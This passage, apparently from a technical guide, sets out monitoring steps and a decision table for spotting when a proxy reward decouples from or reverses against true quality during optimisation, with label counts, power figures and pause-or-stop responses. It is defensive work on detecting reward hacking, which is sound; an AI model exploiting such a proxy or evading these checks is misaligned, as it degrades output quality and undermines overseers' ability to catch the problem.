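7. If KL divergence, energy loss or another label-free signal changes sharply, collect more gold labels. Do not treat the change as proof of harm.
8. After an alarm, pause the run and compare the current checkpoint with an earlier one on new prompts. Keep the better of the two.

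Step 5 requires about 1,040 labels per check, or 5,200 for the run's five checks. With a 1% false-alarm rate per check, the test of Pearson's correlation has about 80% power to detect a correlation of 0.12 in either direction. A developer with fewer labels can still use the procedure, but it will detect only stronger reversals.

The table shows how to read the two measures from step 5 together. "Near zero" means the whole confidence interval is close to zero, for example between −0.1 and 0.1. A wide interval around zero means only that there are too few labels.

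| State | Pearson's correlation | General measure | Likely meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Clearly positive | Above the shuffled cutoff | Higher-scoring outputs are still better | Continue to the next check |
| Decoupled | Near zero | Below the cutoff | The proxy no longer helps to find better outputs | Pause and repair the proxy |
| Reversed | Clearly negative | Above the cutoff | Further optimisation is likely to reduce quality | Stop and confirm against an earlier checkpoint |
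| Bent | Near zero | Above the cutoff | Quality may peak at middling scores, dip there, or vary more at some scores than others | Plot quality against the proxy, and stop if it falls at the top |
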